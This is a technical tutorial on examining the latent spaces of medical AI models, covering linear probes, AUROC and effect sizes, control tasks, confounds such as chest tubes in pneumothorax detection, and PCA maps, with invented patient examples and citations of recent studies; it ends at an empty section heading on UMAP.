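# Inspecting the latent spaces of medical AI models with linear probes, two-dimensional maps and concept vectors

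## What a latent space is and what a clinician can ask of it

A medical AI model turns each chest radiograph, ECG or health record into a list of numbers, which it then uses to compute its answer. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in what is called the model's latent space, so the data from a hospital's patients form a cloud of points. The answer is usually short, such as a probability of pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The list is much longer and may also contain information about the patient's age, the scanner, or a finding that nobody trained the model to report.

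Linear probes test whether a simple classifier can identify a clinical finding from these lists of numbers. UMAP and t-SNE plot the lists as points on a two-dimensional map. Concept activation vectors measure how a model's output responds to a property that a clinician can name, such as a microaneurysm in a retinal photograph.

In *The Latent Space Hypothesis*, Patel (2025) gives the example of a model that might compress a brain MRI of 16.7 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) into 256 numbers. Patel also treats every scan, voice recording or gene profile as a partial view of one underlying physiological state. The methods for inspecting a latent space do not depend on this hypothesis about biology. They need only a model that computes a list of numbers for each patient.

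### One chest radiograph, step by step

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the results to the next layer. An activation vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 to recognise 14 chest findings. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which means that it slides small filters across the image. The radiograph enters as a grid of 320 × 320 grey values, or 102,400 in all. After the last block of convolutional layers, the network holds a coarser grid of 10 × 10 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. Each of these 1,024 channels responds to some visual pattern, and its 100 values record how strongly the pattern shows at each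 position. The total is still 102,400 numbers, so the network has so far changed how the image is described without making the description shorter.

Pooling shortens the representation by averaging each channel over the 100 positions, which leaves an activation vector of 1,024 numbers, one per channel. The vector records how much of each pattern the image contains on average, but not where the patterns are, except that some channels respond only to patterns in particular places.

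One more layer turns the vector into outputs. For each finding, it has 1,024 weights and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight, sums the products to get the dot product of the two lists, and adds the bias. The result is the logit, the model's raw score for that finding, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit into a probability. Logits of −2, 0 and 2 become probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, respectively.

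Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. It cuts the same radiograph into a 20 × 20 grid of patches and represents each patch as a token, here a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds a class token to these 400, which gathers information from the others as they pass through the layers. The model computes the 14 logits from the class token alone.

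### Pooling and the choice of layer

So one image has many activation vectors, and someone has to choose which to use. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared three from the same pass through a transformer: the class token (or the nearest equivalent), the mean of all patch tokens, and the mean of only the patch tokens that overlap a box around the lesion.

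The choice of vector matters for small findings. The encoders Muthyala and colleagues used include RAD-DINO, which Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024). *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes how RAD-DINO divides a 518 × 518 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. In the collection of annotated lesions that Muthyala and colleagues drew on, the median box around a lung nodule covers about 0.19% of the radiograph, the area of two or three patches. In a mean over all 1,369 tokens, the nodule's patches supply roughly one part in five hundred, and the rest is ribs, heart and normal lung. They supply nearly everything in a mean over the box, but computing that mean requires knowing where the nodule is. To interpret a claim that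 a model "does not represent" nodules, a clinician needs to know which vector the test used.

The choice of layer also matters. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in computer vision, which found that early layers represent edges and textures while later ones represent parts of objects and whole concepts. The last layer before the output is the natural place to study a particular prediction. An earlier layer may still hold detail that later layers discard, so *MVP-CBM* (2025), a method for explaining medical image classifiers, takes the class token and the patch tokens from every layer of its encoder. Models that answer questions in words consist of a vision tower that encodes the image, a connector, and a language model, and Zhu and colleagues examined the layers of all three.

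Each model has its own coordinates. Muthyala and colleagues report vector lengths of 512 for BiomedCLIP, 768 for RAD-DINO, 1,152 for MedSigLIP and 4,096 for the largest model they tested. Even when two models' vectors have the same length, the 17th number in one has no counterpart in the other. Patel notes that two hospitals could train systems that arrange the same patients differently, one by anatomy and the other by disease mechanism, and that both arrangements could be accurate. A statement about "the latent space" is therefore complete only if it specifies the model, the layer and the pooling rule.

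### ECGs, tissue slides and health records

The same steps apply to other kinds of data. Researchers divide an image into patches, a physiological signal into short windows or a clinical note into medical terms, and the model computes a vector for each piece. *CADENCE* (2026), a study of a model for 12-lead ECGs, takes vectors for more than nine million ECG tokens from the model's sixth layer. Each point in that space represents one piece of a recording, so a researcher who wants one point per patient has to pool the vectors.

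Pooling is especially easy to see with tissue slides, since one slide can yield tens of thousands of pieces. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) cuts breast cancer slides into tiles of 224 × 224 pixels and drops those with too little tissue. It passes the rest through a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change, and by default averages the tile vectors into a single vector per patient. This averaging dilutes the signal from a small focus of tumour, just as pooling dilutes the signal from a nodule on a radiograph.

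Attention pooling is a common alternative. In the version *GCE-MIL* (2026) describes, each tile i has a vector hᵢ of 1,024 numbers, and a small trained function gives the tile a score zᵢ. The tile's weight is αᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The slide's vector is the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, so a few tiles with high scores can dominate it.

*Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses both chest radiographs and electronic health records. An encoder turns the radiograph into a vector. A small network then maps this vector into the space that holds the vectors from the patient's record, so that the model can combine the two before it predicts respiratory failure.

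### Six invented patients

A clinician might look for clinical phenotypes or concepts in these vectors. A clinical phenotype is an observable trait of a patient, such as a diagnosis, a finding on a scan or a measured value. Phenotypes include traits that are not diseases, such as the sex, age, weight and body mass index that Pérez-García and colleagues tried to read from chest radiographs. A concept is a property that a clinician can name, usually defined for the model by a set of examples. *MVP-CBM*, for instance, uses descriptions of the colour, border and shape of skin lesions, such as "uniformly tan". Pleural effusion is a phenotype when it is a patient's label, but it can also be a concept when a set of effusion images defines it.

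Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that a model gives six patients these vectors:

| Patient | Pleural effusion | Activation vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (4, 1) | 3 |
| B | yes | (5, 2) | 3 |
| C | yes | (6, 3) | 3 |
| D | no | (1, 1) | 0 |
| E | no | (2, 2) | 0 |
| F | no | (3, 3) | 0 |

A direction in this space is also a pair of numbers, which give the distance to move along each axis. The dot product of a patient's vector with a direction is a score for how far the patient lies along it. For the direction (1, −1), patient A scores 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The last column of the table lists this score for every patient, and it separates the groups perfectly.

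A cut-off halfway, at 1.5, gives a boundary line made up of all points whose first number exceeds the second by exactly 1.5. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and the general name for any number of dimensions is a hyperplane. A hyperplane is the set of all vectors h for which w · h + b = 0, where w is a direction, b is a constant and the dot stands for the dot product. Here w is (1, −1) and b is −1.5. The network's last layer also computes w · h + b, so if a model used these values for its effusion output, patients A, B and C would each have a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. The other three would each have a logit of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

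Other boundaries work too. The first number is enough to separate the groups, since it is at least 4 with effusion and at most 3 without. The second number can't separate them on its own, because it takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both groups.

### Three questions about the same points

A clinician can ask whether a simple rule can detect the finding from the vector. For the six patients, the hyperplane above is such a rule. With real data, a researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that searches for such a hyperplane, and tests it on patients who were not in the probe's training data. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

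A clinician can ask which patients the model places close together. Close neighbours may differ on a finding even when a straight line perfectly separates patients who have it from those who don't, as it does for effusion here. Patient A lies 1.4 units from B, 2.2 from E and F, and 2.8 from C, so two of A's three nearest neighbours have no effusion. UMAP and t-SNE draw maps of such neighbourhoods for thousands of patients at once. Closeness is also weak evidence about cause. In Patel's example, patients with hypertension and patients with kidney disease may lie near each other because either condition leads to the other, or because something else causes both.

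To find out whether a finding changes the output, someone has to move a vector or alter the input and observe the result. Suppose the six-patient model has two outputs, the effusion logit above and a triage logit for urgent review that equals the vector's second number minus 2. The average patient without effusion is at (2, 2) and the average patient with effusion is at (5, 2), so the direction from the first group to the second is along the first axis. Moving patient A one unit in that direction, from (4, 1) to (5, 1), raises the effusion logit from 1.5 to 2.5 but leaves the triage logit at −1. The vector contains information about the effusion, but the triage output does not depend on it. No probe would reveal this, though a radiologist would want to know it about a triage tool.

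Concept activation vectors and direct interventions on the model address this question, though the answer depends on which direction represents the concept. The direction (1, −1) separates the groups just as well, but a step along it also lowers the second number, and the triage logit falls.

Heatmaps are the explanation that clinicians meet most often, and they leave all three questions open. A heatmap colours the regions of an image that contributed to an output. Chapagai and colleagues show that, in a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, the class activation map gives each of the 100 grid positions its own weighted sum of channels, and these values add up to exactly 100 times the difference between the logit and the bias. The popular Grad-CAM method keeps the positive part of this map. The map therefore divides a score that the model has already given among the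 positions it came from. It covers one image, so it cannot show which patients lie together. It also doesn't identify which property of a highlighted region mattered. A chest drain lies in the same pleural space as the fluid it removes, so a bright patch there could reflect either. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that heatmaps rarely distinguish what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it, and that clinicians may think heatmaps explain the mechanism when they do not.

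### What the clinician contributes

None of the methods works from the numbers alone. A probe needs patients whose status someone has recorded, and the source of those labels matters. The collections that Chapagai and colleagues used include one with labels that software extracted from radiology reports and another with labels from the consensus of five radiologists. "Effusion" is therefore not quite the same phenotype in the two, and a probe trained on either will learn how that collection was labeled along with the finding.

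Clinicians also name the patterns in a latent space. To name a cluster on a map, someone has to open the images and recognise what they share, while a concept is defined for the model only by the examples an expert has picked. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, list necrosis, cribriform glands (glands with a sieve-like pattern, used in grading prostate cancer) and mitotic figures among the concepts that pathologists would recognise. They caution that such annotations are expensive and that experts disagree about them. A name can also mislead, because the pattern a model has learned for "stroma" may come to differ from what a pathologist means by the word.

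Innani and colleagues separate the question of whether a pattern makes medical sense from the question of whether it affects the model. They use "causal validity" for the effect on the prediction, which an experiment on the model can test, and "causability" for whether the explanation gives an expert a clinically meaningful understanding. The edge of a slide might change a cancer prediction, but a pathologist can see at once that it has no medical meaning. Cribriform glands would be a sensible reason for a high-grade prediction even if the model did not rely on them, and only a test on the model can show whether it does.

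## Testing whether a clinical finding is linearly separable

A linear probe learns one weight for each number in a model's activation vector, plus a bias, while the model stays frozen. If a rule this simple identifies pleural effusion in new patients, the vectors contain information about either the effusion or something that accompanies it, and it is hard to tell which.

### From labelled cases to a score

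The test starts with cases already labelled for the finding. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 4,758 chest radiographs, half of them with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and another 5,000, half with an enlarged heart. They passed each image through a frozen encoder, kept one vector per image, and trained a single linear layer on the vectors. In each of five rounds, they used 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all of a patient's images in the same part.

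Splitting by patient matters because many patients have several radiographs. If a patient's radiographs are in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by detecting the patient's build or old rib fractures.

The validation cases are for choosing settings. *BioLoom* (2026), which compares 15 frozen encoders on 12 sets of medical images, puts the vectors on a common scale, fits a logistic classifier, and uses validation data to choose among four penalty strengths. The test cases should be used only at the end, because a researcher who tries twenty layers on them and reports the best one will overstate the result.

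### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression is the usual estimator. Like the network's last layer, it turns the logit w · h + b into a probability p with the sigmoid function. It chooses the weights w and bias b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for patients with the finding and 0 for the rest. The sum is small when the probabilities agree with the labels. The last term is the regularisation penalty, which grows with the squared weights, and λ sets its strength.

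The six invented patients show why the penalty is necessary. With the direction (1, −1) and a bias of −1.5, patients A, B and C each had a probability of 0.82. Doubling the weights and the bias raises this to 0.95, and multiplying them by ten raises it to almost 1. The boundary does not move, but the sum keeps falling, so without a penalty the weights would grow for ever.

The difference of means does not require such fitting. A researcher averages the vectors of patients with the finding, subtracts the average of those without it, and scales the result to length 1. Patients A, B and C average (5, 2), and D, E and F average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and a patient's score is the first number in their vector. The boundary lies halfway between the two means, at 3.5. Patient A scores 4, just on the effusion side, and patient F scores 3, just on the other side.

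The two estimators can disagree about a new patient. Someone at (3.4, 0) has no effusion according to the difference of means, but has one according to the direction (1, −1), where their score of 3.4 is well above the cut-off of 1.5. The difference of means does not account for how the numbers vary together within each group. In both groups the second number rises with the first, and the direction (1, −1) cancels this shared variation, which leaves a gap of 2.1 units between the groups instead of 1. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1) when the penalty is weak, and one close to the difference of means when the penalty is very strong.

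*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler estimator as its main method and keeps logistic regression as the alternative. It cites earlier evidence that directions found with the simpler estimator influence a language model's output more than those from more elaborate probes.

### AUROC and Cohen's d

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a probe gives scores of 5, 4 and 2.5 to three held-out patients with an effusion, and 3, 2 and 1 to three without one. Of the nine possible pairs, only 2.5 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The calculation needs no cut-off, but a clinic would have to pick one. A cut-off of 3.5 misses one effusion and raises no false alarms, while 2.25 catches all three effusions and raises one false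 alarm.

Cohen's d measures the distance between the two groups' means in units of their spread: d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores with and without the finding and σ is the standard deviation within a group. Along the first axis, the six invented patients have a mean score of 5 with the finding and 2 without it, and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 3.

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, d determines the AUROC. Subtract the score of a random patient without the finding from that of a random patient with it. The difference is itself normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The AUROC is the chance that this difference exceeds zero, which gives

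AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* extends the result to groups with different spreads, if σ² is the average of the two variances.

Mall and colleagues report both d and AUROC, so the relationship between them can be checked. For pleural effusion, d is 1.08, which gives a predicted AUROC of Φ(1.08/√2) = Φ(0.764) = 0.777. They measured 0.776. With the same normal curves, a cut-off halfway between the means would catch about 71% of the effusions and wrongly flag about 29% of the other patients. The two curves would share 59% of their area, by the overlap formula 2Φ(−|d|/2) in RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R.

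The formula fails for some other findings. Rib fracture has a d of 3.16, which implies an AUROC of 0.987, but the measured AUROC is 0.934. A few fractures with extremely high scores could produce this pattern, because they raise the mean without changing the order of many pairs. When the two measures disagree, the AUROC is the safer guide to how often the probe ranks patients correctly.

Some studies use Fisher's discriminant ratio instead, (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(σ₁² + σ₀²), which equals d²/2 when the spreads are the same. In *TRIPROBE*, Sadough, Hens and colleagues (2026) computed it for muscle signals from rock, paper and scissors hand gestures, in the raw signal, in the latent space and just before the final layer. Paper and scissors were already the hardest pair to separate in the raw signal. Rock and scissors were well separated in the latent space but less so just before the final layer, which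 suggests a fault in the layers between. Their version uses the best single coordinate, so it can miss a finding that only a combination of coordinates reveals.

### Forty-one findings in one radiology model

Harrison.Rad 1.5, which the company Harrison.ai described in July 2026, is a language model that takes in radiographs and drafts reports. Mall and colleagues took its vectors at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both the image and the question. They also tested image vectors from before the model combines them with text. They computed a direction for each finding and kept the layer where it worked best.

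On held-out data, the mean AUROC was 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 musculoskeletal findings. The table lists the three strongest and three weakest findings in each group.

| Chest finding | AUROC | d | Musculoskeletal finding | AUROC | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 0.999 | 3.26 | Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | 3.22 |
| Hyperinflation | 0.995 | 3.43 | Bone cyst | 0.985 | 3.32 |
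| Endotracheal tube | 0.965 | 2.30 | Osteomyelitis | 0.969 | 2.81 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | 1.08 | Dislocation | 0.813 | 1.27 |
| Consolidation | 0.781 | 1.05 | Joint effusion | 0.803 | 1.53 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.776 | 1.08 | Fracture | 0.800 | 1.22 |

Devices and distinctive shapes tend to separate well. The general fracture label scores 0.800, while spiral fractures score 0.961 and comminuted fractures (bone broken into several pieces) score 0.951. A single direction for "fracture" has to cover every kind of break in every bone, so a broad label may score poorly even when the model distinguishes its subtypes.

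These scores may be too high, because Mall and colleagues appear to have chosen each finding's best layer using the same held-out data they used to score it. They also describe AUROCs for diffuse findings, including pulmonary oedema, pneumonia and an enlarged heart, as ranging from the high 0.8s to the low 0.9s, but their table gives 0.853, 0.843 and 0.832 for these three.

They then compared the directions. The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. The mean absolute cosine was 0.335 among the chest findings and 0.305 among the musculoskeletal ones, so the directions for different findings are substantially related. The closest chest pair was atelectasis (collapse of part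 of a lung) and consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material), at 0.77. Central venous catheters and endotracheal tubes had a cosine of 0.75. Among the musculoskeletal findings, osteoarthritis and narrowing of the joint space had a cosine of 0.82, while fracture and spondylosis, a degenerative condition of the spine, pointed in largely opposite directions, at −0.76.

Mall and colleagues conclude that the model organises findings the way a radiologist would group them. At least part of the pattern may instead arise because the findings occur in the same patients. Suppose a model stores atelectasis as +1 on one axis and consolidation as +1 on a perpendicular axis. If 80% of patients with either finding also have the other, compared with 20% of patients without it, the differences of means are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.88, even though the model stores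 the two findings completely separately. Intensive care patients often have both a central line and a breathing tube, and images of spondylosis show the spine while many fracture images show limbs. Repeating the comparison with patients who have only one finding of each pair would help to show how much of the pattern co-occurrence explains.

These scores do not show that the model relies on a direction when it writes a report. Mall and colleagues tested that separately by steering.

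### Heart signals in UK Biobank

Probes can also be used for phenotypes that are not yes-or-no findings and for vectors from data other than radiographs. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentVerse, a tool that fits a series of probes to the same vectors, from a linear probe to a five-layer neural network. If the linear probe predicts a trait well, the trait can be read directly from the vectors. If only the larger networks succeed, the vectors hold it in a more complicated form.

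LatentVerse also measures four other properties. Clusterability is the degree to which the points form compact, separate groups. Robustness is how well scores hold up when the tool adds random noise to the vectors, with 90% of the original score as the limit. To test expressiveness, the tool removes up to half of the coordinates, starting with those that vary most, and tracks how much prediction worsens. Disentanglement describes whether a trait is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread over many. One measure of it is the mutual information gap, (I₁ − I₂)/H, where I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of information about the trait in the two most informative coordinates, and H is the trait's total uncertainty. A gap near 1 means that a single coordinate carries nearly all the information about the trait.

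Alafrange and colleagues applied the tool to ECG and cardiac MRI vectors from UK Biobank, a British collection of health data from volunteers. They first predicted the PQ interval, the time an electrical impulse takes to spread through the atria and reach the ventricles. Because the interval is a measured value, the probe is a regression, scored by R², the share of the variation between patients that the predictions explain. Even simple probes reached a strong R² from the ECG vectors, and the signal was concentrated in fewer coordinates. The MRI vectors predicted the interval less well. A cardiologist would expect this result, since an ECG records electrical conduction and an MRI scan mainly shows structure and motion, so it is a useful check on the method.

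For pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), the MRI vectors instead appeared to carry the stronger signal. The difference did not show up in accuracy because few participants had the diagnosis. If a disease affects 1% of people, a rule that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but detects no cases. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score.

A high AUROC can also be misleading when a disease is rare. If a probe's scores are normally distributed and d is 1.68, its AUROC is 0.88. A cut-off halfway between the means then correctly classifies 80% of the patients with the disease and 80% of those without it. Among 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, the probe flags 80 true cases and 1,980 false ones, so only about 4% of the people it flags have the disease. A good AUROC shows that the vectors carry information about the disease, but it doesn't show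 that the probe would work as a screening test.

Alafrange and colleagues also split the combined vectors into a part shared by the ECG and the MRI scan and a part specific to each. The sexes separated most clearly in the shared part, which suggests that both the ECG and the MRI scan reflect sex.

### Enough dimensions separate anything

With enough dimensions, a probe can separate its training patients perfectly whatever their labels are. A linear probe has d weights and one bias, where d is now the number of dimensions, so it has d + 1 adjustable values. For d + 1 patients, setting w · h + b = 1 for each patient with the finding and w · h + b = −1 for each patient without it gives d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. These equations have a solution for every possible labelling if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. A probe can therefore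 separate any 513 patients whose 512-number vectors are in general position, even if the labels are random.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more patients. For p points in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane with a bias can separate is

C = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d

out of 2^p possible labellings. For six points in a plane, no three of them on a line, this gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of 64 labellings, exactly half. The share is always one half when p = 2(d + 1). In a large space it drops steeply around that point, as the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, makes clear. For vectors of 512 numbers it gives:

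| Patients | Share of all labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 513 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 1,026 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1.3% |
| 1,200 | about 1 in 4 million |

Many clinical datasets have fewer than 1,000 patients, and some encoders produce vectors of several thousand numbers. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are patients, a linear boundary can usually separate the training patients perfectly, even if their labels are arbitrary. Separability should therefore be judged by the score on held-out patients, where a boundary fitted to arbitrary labels would do no better than chance.

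### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test estimates how well a probe can score by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the patients, refits the probe, scores it on held-out patients, and repeats this hundreds of times. The shuffled scores should centre on an AUROC of 0.5, and their spread shows how far above that a probe can score by luck with that number of patients. If they centre well above 0.5, information from the test data has leaked into the procedure, for instance because the researcher used that data to choose settings.

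Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different baseline. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, which is a strong practical reason to start with a linear probe.

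In medical data, the same patient or hospital can appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by patient prevents the overlap in patients. To account for hospitals, a researcher can use a control from a study of language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only within groups, so that each group keeps its own success rate. The groups in that study are positions in a chain of reasoning, and probes trained on the real labels beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling diagnoses within each hospital would show whether a probe can tell patients apart inside a hospital or has only learned which hospitals have more cases of the disease.

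Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read vectors from a random model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor stand-in for real language. These criticisms matter little when comparing two probes on the same vectors. They matter more when researchers use selectivity to rank layers or models, as in Hewitt and Liang's finding that ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4 points) than its first.

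### Eight encoders and a chest tube

Another limit of shuffling is that it breaks the link between the vectors and anything that accompanies the finding, as well as the link between the vectors and the finding itself. Li and colleagues show how much this can matter in a comparison of linear probes trained on eight encoders, six of which had learned from medical images and two from general ones. The last two columns show the share of small pneumothoraces that each probe detected in patients with and without a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air.

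| Encoder | Pneumothorax, AUROC | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Small pneumothorax detected, tube present | Small pneumothorax detected, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.483 |
| MedImageInsights | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.500 |
| CheXagent | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.520 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.517 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.500 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.837 | 0.500 |
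| SigLIP2 (general) | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.440 |
| DINOv2 (general) | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.583 |

The medically trained encoders have higher AUROCs, though BiomedCLIP barely beats the general encoders on pneumothorax, and CheXagent's training data included the pneumothorax images. However, the last two columns show that the probes found 84% to 97% of small pneumothoraces when a tube was present and only 44% to 58% when there was none. (Li and colleagues call these figures sensitivities in the text, but a supplementary table labels them AUROC.) The estimates without a tube are rough because they come from 138 images across five test sets, but the gap appears in all eight encoders.

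This is because about 74% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, against 11% of those without. Predicting pneumothorax from the presence of a tube alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.81, not far below the 0.87 of the weakest probes. A tube also means that the pneumothorax has already been found and treated, so the probe does worst on untreated patients, for whom an alert would be most useful.

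The probe learned to associate tubes with pneumothorax from the labels Li and colleagues gave it. This does not mean that the encoders confuse tubes with air, since an encoder such as DINOv2 learned from general photographs. Training a new probe on patients without tubes would show whether the vectors contain information about the pneumothorax itself.

A permutation test does not rule out such a cue. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to recognise which of three kinds of reasoning a language model was using. The probe was 100% accurate and passed a permutation test with p < 0.0002. But each kind of reasoning came from a different set of questions, with its own format. When they removed from the vectors everything a linear model could predict from the question set, the number of answer options and the response length,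 accuracy fell to 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the whole separation. Their design can't quite establish that, because the question set and the kind of reasoning coincided perfectly, so removing one also removed the other. The experiment does show that no analysis of those vectors could have told the two apart. A study would have the same problem if every patient with a disease came from one hospital and every healthy patient from another. The remedy is to collect cases where the two factors don't coincide, such as healthy patients from the first hospital.

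### Why a finding may score low

A low probe score may mean that the model has no information about the finding, but other causes are common. Pooling is one, because a small lesion contributes little to a summary of the whole image. When Muthyala and colleagues probed for lung nodules using the class token, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 across five encoders. With RAD-DINO's class token, it was 0.854 for images with larger nodules and 0.611 for those with smaller ones. Averaging only the patches that overlapped the nodule raised the range across encoders to between 0.90 and 0.96. Part of that gain may come from location, because the comparison patches came from random places in other images and nodules do not occur at random places.

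The vector may also encode the finding in a form that no straight boundary can separate. Suppose one coordinate records the PQ interval exactly, and the label is "abnormal", meaning shorter than 120 milliseconds or longer than 200. Patients at 100 and 220 are abnormal, and patients at 150, 160 and 170 are normal. Both groups average 160, so the difference of means is zero and the AUROC along this coordinate is 0.5, although the vector contains everything needed for the diagnosis. Alafrange and colleagues built a similar case with simulated data and ten classes. A linear probe was 11% accurate, which is about chance, while a five-layer network reached 44%. A clinician who suspects this problem can probe for short and long intervals separately, without the risk of memorisation that comes with a larger probe.

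Wrong labels lower the score as well, and by a predictable amount if the errors are random. Let A be the AUROC against the true diagnoses. Let α be the share of patients labelled positive who don't have the finding, and β the share labelled negative who do. If the errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores, the measured value is

0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

With a true AUROC of 0.95, α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the measured AUROC is 0.84. Errors on this scale are plausible when software extracts the labels from radiology reports. For one of their large collections, Muthyala and colleagues followed the common convention of counting every finding that the software had marked "uncertain" as absent.

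Errors that follow a pattern can instead inflate a probe's score. If the software marks an effusion whenever a report mentions a drain, a probe that detects drains will match the labels and score well. Only a test set that radiologists have labelled from the images would expose the mistake.

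## Drawing the latent space as a two-dimensional map

A two-dimensional map places patients with similar activation vectors near each other. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels for a finding chosen in advance, and the clinician colours the points afterwards. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the relationships among vectors of several hundred numbers, so every method preserves some and loses others. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which patients' vectors differ most, while UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep each patient's nearest neighbours close.

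### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average vector from every patient's vector. The first principal component is the direction along which the patients' scores then vary most. The second component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A PCA map plots each patient's scores on the first two components.

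For the six invented patients, the average vector is (3.5, 2), and the first principal component, about (0.96, 0.26), accounts for 86% of the variance. Patient A, who has an effusion, scores 0.22 on this component, and patient F, who doesn't, scores −0.22. The gap between the groups is therefore only 0.44 units, compared with 2.1 along the direction (1, −1). PCA doesn't use the labels, so a finding that causes little of the overall variation may hardly show on the map.

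Overlap on a map is weak evidence that a model cannot tell two groups apart. In a small project, *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, Dahes (2025) trained networks to sort mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. In the simplest network, the first three components held about 87% of the variance, but benign and malignant cases overlapped in the plots. The network still recognised malignant cases with an AUROC of about 0.99.

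PCA's axes are directions in the latent space, which lets a clinician try to name them. In *The high-dimensional space of human diseases built from diagnosis records*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) used the health histories of more than 151 million Americans to train a small network to predict a deleted diagnosis from the diagnoses around it. This gave each of 547 diseases a vector of 20 numbers. They rotated the vectors with PCA and kept all 20 components, so the distances between diseases did not change.

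To name each axis, Jia and colleagues sorted the diseases into 21 categories and tested which pairs of categories the axis separated. They named the second axis "neuropsychiatric (−) to infectious (+)" and the eighth "ophthalmological (−) to CNS (+)", where CNS means central nervous system. The names describe a statistical difference between categories, and many individual diseases don't fit them. For example, the disease at the negative end of the eighth axis is a congenital anomaly of the male genitals.

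### How UMAP links neighbours

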